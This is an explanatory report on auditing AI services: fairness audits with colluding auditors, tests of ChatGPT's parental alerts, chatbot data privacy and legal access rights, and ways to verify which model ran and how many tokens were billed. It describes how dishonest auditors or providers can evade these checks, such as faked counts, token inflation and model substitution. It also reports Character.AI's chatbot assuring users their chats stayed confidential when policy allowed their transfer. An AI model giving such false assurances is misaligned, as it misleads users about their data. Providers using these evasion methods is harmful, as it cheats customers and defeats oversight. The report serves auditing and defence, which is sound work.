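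People may not want to hand over conversations about their health or money. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that each auditor keep its questions private and share only four numbers: how many questions it asked about each of two groups, and how many positive decisions each group received. The auditors might be hospitals, employers or charities. They add up all the counts and calculate *demographic parity*, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions:

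DP = *a*/*A* − *b*/*B*

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of questions about the two groups, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of positive decisions. Adding the counts before dividing gives an auditor with three questions about a group less influence than one with 3,000. In one test, a small Qwen model labelled 20.8% of online comments mentioning Christians as toxic and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims, so DP was 0.208 − 0.436 = −0.228. The researchers counted a model as fair if DP was between −0.05 and 0.05.

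This measure can't show whether the religion itself changed the label, because the comments about Christians and Muslims were different comments. If more of the comments about Muslims really were abusive, an accurate model would also show a gap. To isolate the effect of religion, a tester would have to use matched pairs, swapping the religion within the same comment.

Pooling also lets a dishonest auditor distort the result. The provider is assumed to answer everyone normally, but it may have an accomplice among the auditors who invents counts that pull DP towards zero. Nobody can check these counts, because auditors don't see each other's questions. In a test with 20 honest auditors and a model that sorted biographies by occupation, one accomplice made a slightly unfair model pass every time, and two did the same for a very unfair model.

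The proposed defence, Auditopus, spreads the audit over many rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same set of questions, so its rates stay fairly steady, while an accomplice has to keep adjusting its counts to cancel everyone else's. New counts that are *S* standard deviations away from what the old ones predict get a weight of 1/(1 + *S*)². The weight is a quarter when *S* is 1 and about 1% when *S* is at its maximum of 8.

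On the biographies, with one to 19 accomplices, an unfair model passed in 97% of audits without a defence and in 3% with Auditopus. Two standard ways of discarding outliers did worse, at 24% and 41%, because they also discarded honest auditors who asked unusual questions. Slightly unfair models were still the hardest to catch. With 19 accomplices among 39 auditors, Auditopus passed a slightly unfair model in 20% of audits.

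These results come from two small published models used to sort texts, not from chatbots. The defence also depends on accomplices changing their figures. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who stay consistent can evade this kind of detection, though they could no longer react to the honest auditors. A provider that already knew how unfair its model was could perhaps give several accomplices suitable false figures from the start. A provider that recognised the auditors' questions could give them fairer answers and would need no accomplice.

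### Four teenagers and their parents

ChatGPT lets parents link their account to their teenager's. According to *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may notify a parent if its systems and trained reviewers identify signs of serious self-harm concerns. The parent does not see the conversation, so a parent who receives no notification cannot tell whether nothing happened or the alert failed.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, tested the parental alerts in October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the researchers set up four free accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and linked each to a parent account. After waiting at least a day, they asked each account the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The British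 and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received none when the researchers stopped checking, at least five days after the test.

The two silent accounts show that the alert can fail, but four accounts are too few to show how often. With two failures in four, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 7% to 93%, so the alert might fail rarely or nearly always. The split between Europe and North America is also weak evidence of a regional difference. If two of the four alerts failed at random, both failures would be on the same continent a third of the time.

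Estimating the failure rate to within ten percentage points would take about 97 pairs of accounts. To support a claim that the alert fails less than 5% of the time, 59 pairs would all have to produce a warning. Asking more questions can't make up for having too few accounts, because one parent's alerts all depend on the same account.

Press reports have blurred this point. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the center's statement that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That may fairly describe three alerts in 120 conversations, but half of the parents received one.

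The 41% in that headline is the share of first replies that the researchers judged harmful, 49 out of 120. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the others, often presenting the question as homework or fiction, which raised the total to 98, or 82%. Brinsa notes that neither figure shows how often an ordinary teenager would get a harmful answer. The figures also don't show how much the teenage protections helped, because the test had no adult accounts for comparison. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. That objection is relevant to whether ChatGPT is worse than its competitors, but it doesn't explain the two missing alerts.

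The same group, then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had run a larger test for *Fake friend* (2025). Researchers held long conversations while posing as three invented 13-year-olds. They also collected 1,200 replies through the API and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. The API replies came from the model without the protections of a teenage account, so the 53% can't serve as a baseline for the later 41%.

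### A larger test and OpenAI's reply

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts in the summer of 2026, about half of them after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of extra settings, instructions and filters for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for all minors. The institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).

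To test the alerts, the institute's testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts, linked them to parent accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted up to an hour. None of these parent accounts received an alert. Elsewhere in the test, two accounts registered to 13-year-olds produced four alerts. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single conversation is.

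OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and added this to its help pages. The institute then found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group. If only five had been linked long enough, getting no alerts from any of them would still be compatible with an alert rate of up to 45%. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. Its headline makes the alerts look rarer than they were, because all 450 prompts came from one account and OpenAI does not promise an alert for each prompt.

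Comparing the two organisations' tests helps to narrow down the explanations:

| | Institute: new accounts | Institute: accounts with alerts | Center: new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Free | Paid | Free |
| Linked before testing | Under three hours for some | Not stated | At least a day |
| Accounts | More than 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Accounts with an alert | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The institute's two groups of accounts differed in plan, in history and perhaps in how long they had been linked, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The center's British and Irish accounts were new and free, yet their parents received warnings within minutes, so weeks of history aren't necessary for a warning, at least about suicide and self-harm. The institute's dates also fit poorly with its explanation. One of its alerts came from a conversation on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing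 began, so that account had weeks of history only if the testers had already been using it.

A matched test could show whether the time since an account was linked affects the alert rate. Testers would open new accounts on the same plan and split them into two equal groups, linking one group an hour before the conversation and the other a full day before. They would follow the same script with every account. Detecting a rise in the alert rate from 50% to 80% would take 39 accounts in each group.

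The comparison of ChatGPT before and after the launch has a similar weakness. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. Among replies to the 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. If the replies were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 3% of comparisons. The share offering any resource fell only from 77% to 74%, which could easily be chance. Parents can reasonably worry about the missing hotlines whatever the reason, but the test can't show that the teenage settings caused the drop.

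The timing of alerts also varied. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another arrived after three days, while both alerts after the launch arrived within an hour. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media found that alerts often took more than 24 hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists facts that outsiders lack, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts usually take and how often the system fails to send one when it should. OpenAI could count the linked accounts and measure the delays from its own records. Finding missed alerts would be harder, even for OpenAI, because someone would have to read a sample of teenagers' conversations that its systems had not flagged.

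## Finding out what happens to a conversation afterwards

Company staff may read adults' chats as well as teenagers', and companies put chats to other uses long after the reply appears. For a consumer chatbot, the user's position is roughly this:

| What may happen to a chat | What the user can see | What the user can switch off | What the user must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The chat history | Single chats, by deleting them or using a temporary mode | That copies in logs and backups disappear too |
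| Human review | A general warning at most | Nothing completely | Who read which chats, and why |
| Training | A setting | Future use, at most providers | That the company obeys the setting |
| Memory profile | The list of saved memories | Memory, or single entries | That the list is complete |
| Advertising | The ads | Personalisation | Which chats influenced the choice of ad |
| Connected services | A list of linked apps | Some of the links | What the other service keeps |
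| Disclosure to a court | Usually nothing | Nothing | That the company hands over no more than it must |
| Sale of the company | Notices and news reports | Little, short of deleting the account in time | That the buyer keeps the seller's promises |

The airline's passenger is worse off because the assistant may offer her none of these settings, and both the airline and the provider may keep a copy of what she wrote.

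### What the companies' documents disclose

Three studies have compared what companies tell consumers about their chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market by some estimates. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some offered no opt-out, and some kept chats indefinitely. The rules were hard to find, and OpenAI's were spread over at least six documents. The researchers wrote "appear" because the policies often left out essential information.

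King and colleagues based their count of six on policies from May 2025, but Anthropic did not start training on consumer chats by default until September of that year. Before then, it trained on them only if the user had submitted feedback.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the privacy controls on Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi in *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*. They found that users could control some data by typing requests in ordinary language, which is flexible but often ambiguous. If a user tells a chatbot to forget her divorce, for example, she may not know whether it will delete a saved memory, the original chat or neither. It was also unclear who owned shared conversations. The researchers reviewed the platforms between November 2024 and January 2025, so their study is a better guide to the kinds of control that exist than to today's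 menus.

The most recent comparison is by the law professor Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, who collected documents and screenshots from five services between 1 and 23 February 2026. Most let users opt out of training, but the opt-outs have catches:

| Service | Training on by default | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation for training |
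| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning it off also stops the service from saving chats, except for up to 72 hours |
| Claude | Yes | Leaving training on extends storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chat |
| Grok | Yes | Rating a reply can override the opt-out, and X and grok.com have separate settings |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | The policy mentions an opt-out but does not clearly explain how to use it |

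Christakis's summary lists all five as training on conversations by default, although the evidence for DeepSeek does not fully support this. ChatGPT and Grok users who have opted out should also avoid the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

All five companies reserve the right to let people read chats, even if the user has opted out of training. Only Gemini prominently warns users on screen that people may read their chats. Christakis found that reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. All five companies also promise in some form not to sell user data. In a shorter account, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis points out that this promise still allows a company to share chats with contractors, such as cloud companies and firms that supply human reviewers. These contractors usually have to follow the company's instructions, but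 users typically can't find out who they are. Gemini and Grok also exchange data with their owners' other services, often automatically.

Christakis collected these documents before ChatGPT's ads spread beyond the United States. At that time, ad personalisation was on by default, and it used stored memories as well as past chats if memory was also on.

Christakis did not check whether the companies do what their documents say. He writes that the protections rest overwhelmingly on promises. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and similar subjects, with no training on the conversations, no ads, strict limits on staff access and, where possible, hardware that enforces those limits.

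He also asked each chatbot how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. All five called the risk very or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as using a code name for the idea. Their answers are not evidence about the actual risk, since a chatbot cannot check what data its provider trains on or which staff can read conversations.

### Requesting the data under European law

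Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a user in the European Union can demand a copy of her personal data from the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use it. OpenAI is the controller for the ChatGPT app. An airline is normally the controller for its own assistant, and its answer should also cover data that the model provider holds on its behalf.

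Many chatbots have a download button, which is a good place to start. ChatGPT's export mainly contains conversations, account details and feedback. The legal right goes further, so a formal request should ask for:

- conversations, uploaded files and recordings, including deleted ones that the company still holds
- saved memories and anything the company has inferred, such as an estimated age or advertising interests
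- safety flags and the scores that automatic classifiers gave to the user or her chats
- reviewers' notes, with the date and purpose of each occasion on which staff opened a chat
- the names of the organisations that received the data
- the purposes of each use, including training, and how long the company keeps each kind of data

The company has one month to answer. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the user has made several, but it has to tell the user about the delay within the first month. The answer is normally free. The company may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking.

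A company is most likely to leave out inferences, scores and notes, because it may think of them as its own working material. Three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice help the user. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's notes on a user's chat look very similar. In *Pankki S* (2023), it held that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked up his data, though generally not which employees had done so. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), it held that people can usually demand the names of the actual recipients of their data, rather than just categories such as "service providers".

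The right has limits. A company can withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, and it can object that a document contains trade secrets. It may also argue that disclosing a safety score would help users evade its filters. An objection to one item doesn't entitle the company to refuse the whole request.

A user can test whether the company's answer to a request for her data is complete. In the weeks before the request, she keeps a dated list of things the company should have, including a chat, an uploaded file, a rating and a saved memory. If one of them is missing from the answer and she hasn't deleted it, the answer is incomplete. If the company left out one item in ten at random, a list of 20 items would reveal a gap 88% of the time. But a company is more likely to leave out a whole category, so a list with one item of each kind is a better test than a list of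 20 chats.

This doesn't work for scores and reviewers' notes, because the user never sees the company create them, so she has to compare the company's answer with its own documents. According to Christakis, one provider may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it, and the scores for seven. If a company's policy mentions such scores and its answer contains none, the user can ask whether it has none about her or is withholding them. She can't verify the reply, but she can take the discrepancy to a data protection authority.

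### Deleted chats and the New York Times case

A user who deletes a chat can see it disappear from her history, but she can't check whether copies remain on the company's servers, in its backups or in its review files. If a later access request returns the chat, that proves the company still had it. If the request returns nothing, that proves little, because the search may have missed the same copies the deletion missed.

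For more than four months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep chats that ChatGPT users had deleted, which it normally removed from its systems within 30 days. The New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement, and the news publishers in the case argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, such as replies that reproduced their articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order overrode users' privacy choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

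The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans and much of the API traffic. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers whose contracts required OpenAI to keep no data. Passengers using an airline's chatbot might therefore have been better protected than people using ChatGPT directly, because of a contract the passengers had never seen.

Users could not have detected any of this from the app, because deleted chats vanished from their histories as usual. They could learn of the change from the court's order, press reports and a statement from OpenAI in early June. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

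OpenAI said it stored the retained chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could open them. In November 2025, Judge Wang issued a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld it in January 2026. Removing names and addresses helps, but someone who describes her illness, employer and family in one conversation may still be recognisable.

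A court with jurisdiction over a company can therefore override the company's promise to delete chats, even if the company intends to honour it. The preservation order also covered temporary chats, because it applied to logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

### Testing a training opt-out

A user who has opted out of training might try to check whether the company is honouring her choice. She makes up 100 random codes of the same length, picks one at random, and types it into several chats with training turned off. She keeps the other 99 to herself. When the company releases a new model, a friend with a separate account tests how readily it completes each code from its first few characters. The friend runs the test because, on the user's own account, the chatbot might retrieve the code from memory or past chats.

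If the model had never seen any of the codes, the planted one would come first only once in a hundred tests. A first place would therefore be good evidence that the code had entered the training data. Any other result would provide almost no evidence either way, because models don't memorise most text that appears only a few times, and the company may have removed random strings before training or saved the chats for a later model.

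Researchers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. To show that a model was trained on a particular text, they need similar text that the model has certainly not seen. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) solves this for some datasets by using random strings that already occur on the web, such as shortened links. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model predicts the old ones better. Two public training datasets, the Pile and Dolma, contained 30,637 and 23,571 types of such string respectively. One person's chat history would contain very few, so the method is much more useful for auditing a large dataset than for a single user.

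Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only part of what companies do with chats. Christakis notes that "improvement" can mean training the next model, adjusting its behaviour, building safety filters or analysing how people use the product. A chat that helped to train a filter might leave no trace in the chatbot's replies. To confirm that an opt-out works, an auditor would have to follow the user's records through the company's systems, which users cannot access.

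### What a model associates with a name

A different kind of check tests what a model will produce about a particular person. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) describe a browser tool they built for this, called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe). A user enters their full name and chooses from 50 characteristics, such as eye colour, occupation or phone number.

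Suppose a user's eyes are blue. The LMP2 tool sends the model sentences that give her name and end in a fragment of the answer, and asks it to restore the last word. One fragment is "bl", from the true answer, and 20 others begin with random letters. If the model keeps returning "blue" even when the fragment doesn't fit, it associates that word strongly with her name. The tool repeats this with up to five wordings, compares the results with those for a generic person, and shows the user the model's top answers with a confidence score.

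The researchers first tried the method on eight models, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. The models' confidence was clearly higher for the famous people, but it could also be high for the invented ones, with answers such as "+1" for a phone number or "ambidextrous" for handedness. A high confidence score therefore doesn't prove that a model contains any information about the person.

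The studies with the public had 458 participants, all adults living in the EU. Of these, 155 answered a survey and 303 used the tool with GPT-4o. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 characteristics. Its accuracy was about 74% for hair or eye colour, 77.8% for native language, 82.9% for sexual orientation and 94.4% for sex or gender.

Average accuracy was 45% across all the characteristics participants chose to test. A model can guess many of these from a name or from what is common. It could probably do about as well on sexual orientation by answering "heterosexual" for everyone. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the others. The true fragments may also have helped, since "bl" nearly reveals "blue", although the comparison with a generic person should correct for some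 of that.

Staufer and colleagues argue that high accuracy on less common traits, such as blue eyes, suggests a model is doing more than guessing the most common answer. They also warn that a correct answer doesn't prove the model memorised a record about that person. A correct full date of birth would be stronger evidence, since a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. The study provides little evidence about the facts most people fear a model might reveal. Survey participants worried most about phone numbers, medical conditions and home addresses, but fewer than 3% of those using the tool tested a phone number or a medical condition.

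LMP2 can't show what a chatbot company has stored. It queries the model through the API, outside the user's account, so it has no access to her chat history, saved memories, safety scores or deleted chats. LMP2 could return nothing even if the company held years of her conversations. Clearing the chatbot's memory doesn't change the model's associations with her name. Running the test also sends her name and fragments of the true answers to the provider.

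Participants did not consider 87% of the outputs privacy violations, but 72% of participants wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model produced about them. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), a fuller account of the research, raises the question of whether legal rights over personal data should cover the associations a model makes with a person's name. Erasing an association would be harder than deleting a stored chat, because the model has no separate file on each person.

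### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that pose as therapists and doctors. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put the business and users' chat histories up for sale. The US Trustee, a Department of Justice official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court for an independent privacy adviser. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, Smalley (2026) reports that the Trustee's filing described the company's privacy policy as "ambiguous". The policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. But when users asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it told them "Not without your explicit permission" and described itself as a confidential space.

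The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted it to disclose the earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes. A user who had saved a dated copy when she signed up could compare it with the updated policy herself.

The court agreed to appoint an adviser. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe*, an announcement from Oregon's Department of Justice, that the Trustee chose the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected its offer to open the auction. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the offer was $10 million and that the judge allowed it on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm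 Octave Advisors.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data linked chats to users' profiles and internet addresses, and to risk scores that Character.AI had given users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could have resold the data. The attorneys general also cited the company's earlier statement that it did not sell personal information for money.

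Smirks and Pangs won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values its bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, while The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives only the cash part. Character.AI denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the new owner is committed to its privacy standards.

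That explains why the buyer needs the chats, but it doesn't limit what the buyer may do with them later. Any limit would have to come from the sale contract, the court or privacy law. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026 and could still refuse the sale or impose conditions. If the court approves the sale, the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

Character.AI also says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This would meet one of the attorneys general's main demands, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. The buyer may still receive the data of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. Outsiders can't count such accounts, and parents who don't know an account exists can't ask for its deletion.

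## Proving what was run and what was billed

A model provider's customers also have to trust its token counts. The airline pays for every token the model writes, including hidden reasoning that neither the airline nor the passenger can read. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation on this rule and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, for example, that reasoning would cost about 2.6 cents, or $26,240 for a million such requests. If the provider reported 10% more reasoning tokens than the model wrote, the airline would pay an extra $2,624 for the same replies. Tests for substitution can't detect the overcharge because they examine the replies.

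*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this practice *token inflation*. Providers have an incentive to do it because a higher count brings in more money and a false number costs nothing to produce. A provider could also pad the reasoning with filler that takes little compute to generate, or instruct the model to reason for longer than it needs to, in which case the count on the bill would be correct.

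### Estimating a hidden count

Researchers have proposed three main ways to audit the count, including *CoIn* (2025) and PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing*. In CoIn, the provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and makes a *commitment* to them, which is a short code calculated from the data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it no longer matches if the data is changed later. A third-party auditor then checks whether a sample of the blocks is relevant to the answer. PALACE predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer, and flags bills that are far from the prediction. It has to allow large differences because a model can reach the same answer with short or long reasoning.

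The third method, by Velasco and colleagues, is for services that show the reasoning. Even then the count is uncertain, because software can split the same text into tokens in several ways, so "refund" might be one token or two. The auditor therefore checks whether the reported counts are plausible across many replies.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested how far a dishonest provider could overcount before each method noticed:

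| Method | What the auditor checks | Largest overcount that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Relevance of sampled reasoning | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Fit with a predicted length | 247% |
| Velasco and colleagues | Plausibility of counts for visible text | 51% |

An overcount of 1,469% turns a $100 bill for reasoning into one of about $1,569. Passing one of these audits is therefore weak evidence of an honest bill, though these figures are not evidence that any real company overcounts. All three methods depend on evidence from the provider, as does benvanik's estimate of Claude's hidden reasoning, which relies on encrypted signatures that Anthropic produces.

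Charging by the character, which Velasco and colleagues also proposed, would remove the provider's gain from splitting words into more tokens, but customers can't count hidden characters either. For now, the airline can limit how much it could be overcharged per request. OpenAI's API lets a developer set a maximum output length that includes reasoning tokens, and the provider can't bill for more output than that.

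### Checking a random few requests

A dishonest provider gains little unless it cheats often, so an auditor can learn a lot from a small random sample. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, build a complete audit on this idea:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model at full numerical precision.
2. The service answers requests as usual. With each reply and token count, it sends the customer a commitment to the scores behind every choice of token. Storing the data takes about a kilobyte per token.
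3. An auditor sends requests that look like a normal customer's. Only after receiving a reply does the auditor demand a proof for it.
4. The provider runs the request again on the committed model, forces it to choose the same tokens, and compares the new scores with the recorded ones.
5. The provider sends the auditor the differences, with a proof that it calculated them correctly and that the recorded choices produce both the reply and the token count.

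An ordinary rerun wouldn't work, because computers round numbers slightly differently each time, which can change a token and everything after it even if the provider is honest. Forcing the rerun to make the same token choices keeps the two runs aligned.

At each token, the auditor calculates the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the committed model gives the three possible words in the refund answer probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. If the service recorded 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09, the distance is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.02, which could be due to rounding. If a cheaper model had produced probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the distance would be 0.17. The auditor flags a reply if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.1, at too many of its tokens.

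Guo and colleagues tried this on questions about mathematics and general knowledge. The dishonest services either compressed the model to 8-bit numbers or replaced it with a smaller one:

| Claimed model | What ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The claimed model | 0.017% | None |
| Llama 3 70B | The same model, compressed | 1.7% | 5–10% |
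| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | The claimed model | 0.17% | None |
| Qwen3-32B | The same model, compressed | 4.8% | 1–4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

The estimated false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 replies. Only thousands of replies were tested, so this figure is an extrapolation from the most extreme honest replies observed.

### How many checks are enough

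Suppose the provider falsifies 5% of requests, and every check on a falsified request exposes it. As with the search for a rare fault in a chatbot's replies, the chance of catching at least one in 60 random checks is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

The number of checks doesn't depend on how busy the service is, so 60 would be enough for a million requests or a billion.

IMMACULATE's checks are often inconclusive, however, which raises the number considerably. If 5% of requests are false, the auditor needs:

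| Share of false replies that a check exposes | Chance of a catch in 60 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 42% (the weakest result for a smaller model) | 72% | 142 |
| 1.3% (the weakest result for compression) | 4% | about 4,600 |

Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting the provider only if at least four are flagged. By their estimate, an honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audits expose only 1% of the false replies they check, it would fail on about 35% of days and have about a 95% chance of being caught within a week.

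The method assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor. For example, a provider that cheated only the airline would pass every audit of the auditor's own account. The airline could reduce this risk by demanding proofs for its own past requests, because every reply comes with a commitment. The protocol also assumes that the provider wants to save or make money, so it excludes schemes that would require more computing.

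Guo and colleagues did not test token inflation separately. They argue that a provider that adds fictitious tokens is in effect claiming to run a different model with extra steps that do nothing. This argument is reasonable because the proof has to derive the token count from the recorded choices. However, the proof wouldn't help against a provider that made the real model reason for longer than necessary.

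Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, which is practical only because so few requests need one. The prototype still relies on trusted hardware. Its proofs come from a protected area of an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets the provider show, without revealing the weights, that a model it has committed to produced a result. The provider records all the intermediate numbers the model computes and commits to them. The model's rules become equations between these numbers. For example, one number must equal a certain sum of products from the layer before. Checking billions of equations separately would take too long, so the proof combines them into polynomials, which the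 verifier checks at random points.

This works because two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. In the proof system that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes, the random points for these checks come from a set of about 2¹²⁴. If the provider's numbers gave the wrong polynomial, the chance of it passing at one random point would be at most

1,000 / 2¹²⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁵

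The provider has to commit to its numbers before it learns which point the check will use, so it can't choose them to suit that point. To keep the weights secret, a zero-knowledge system also mixes random values into everything it reveals.

These proofs used to be impractical for large models. *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its costs on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026, is a useful comparison:

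| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
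| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The cost ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style service and Sable's is Solberg's own software. Proving every reply at 72 times the normal cost would be too expensive for most chatbots. Proving one in 1,000, chosen at random, would add about 7% to the total cost.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks most likely after the preceding text, according to Solberg. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random sampling that chatbots normally use to pick between likely words, and a provider can cut a reply short and still prove the shortened version. Sable's proofs cover the entire reply, including the random sampling and the point where the reply stops. But they leak information, and about 20,000 of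 them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already published.

Both systems must also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-ranked token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Llama did at 91% to 93%. A provider must therefore either serve the altered model or offer proofs about a model slightly different from the one it serves.

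*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. The design would cover hidden instructions, hidden reasoning and the token counts on the bill, which makes it the closest of these systems to a proof of honest billing. It is still far from a commercial service. Song is an independent researcher, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. At the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song considers the default limit adequate against common cheats such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model.

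Other researchers accept weaker guarantees for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI* has the provider commit to the entire computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveal a random path through it. The verifier can check that path in about 12 milliseconds. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reuses software that already keeps a customer's input secret, and reports one check 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a 7-billion-parameter model.

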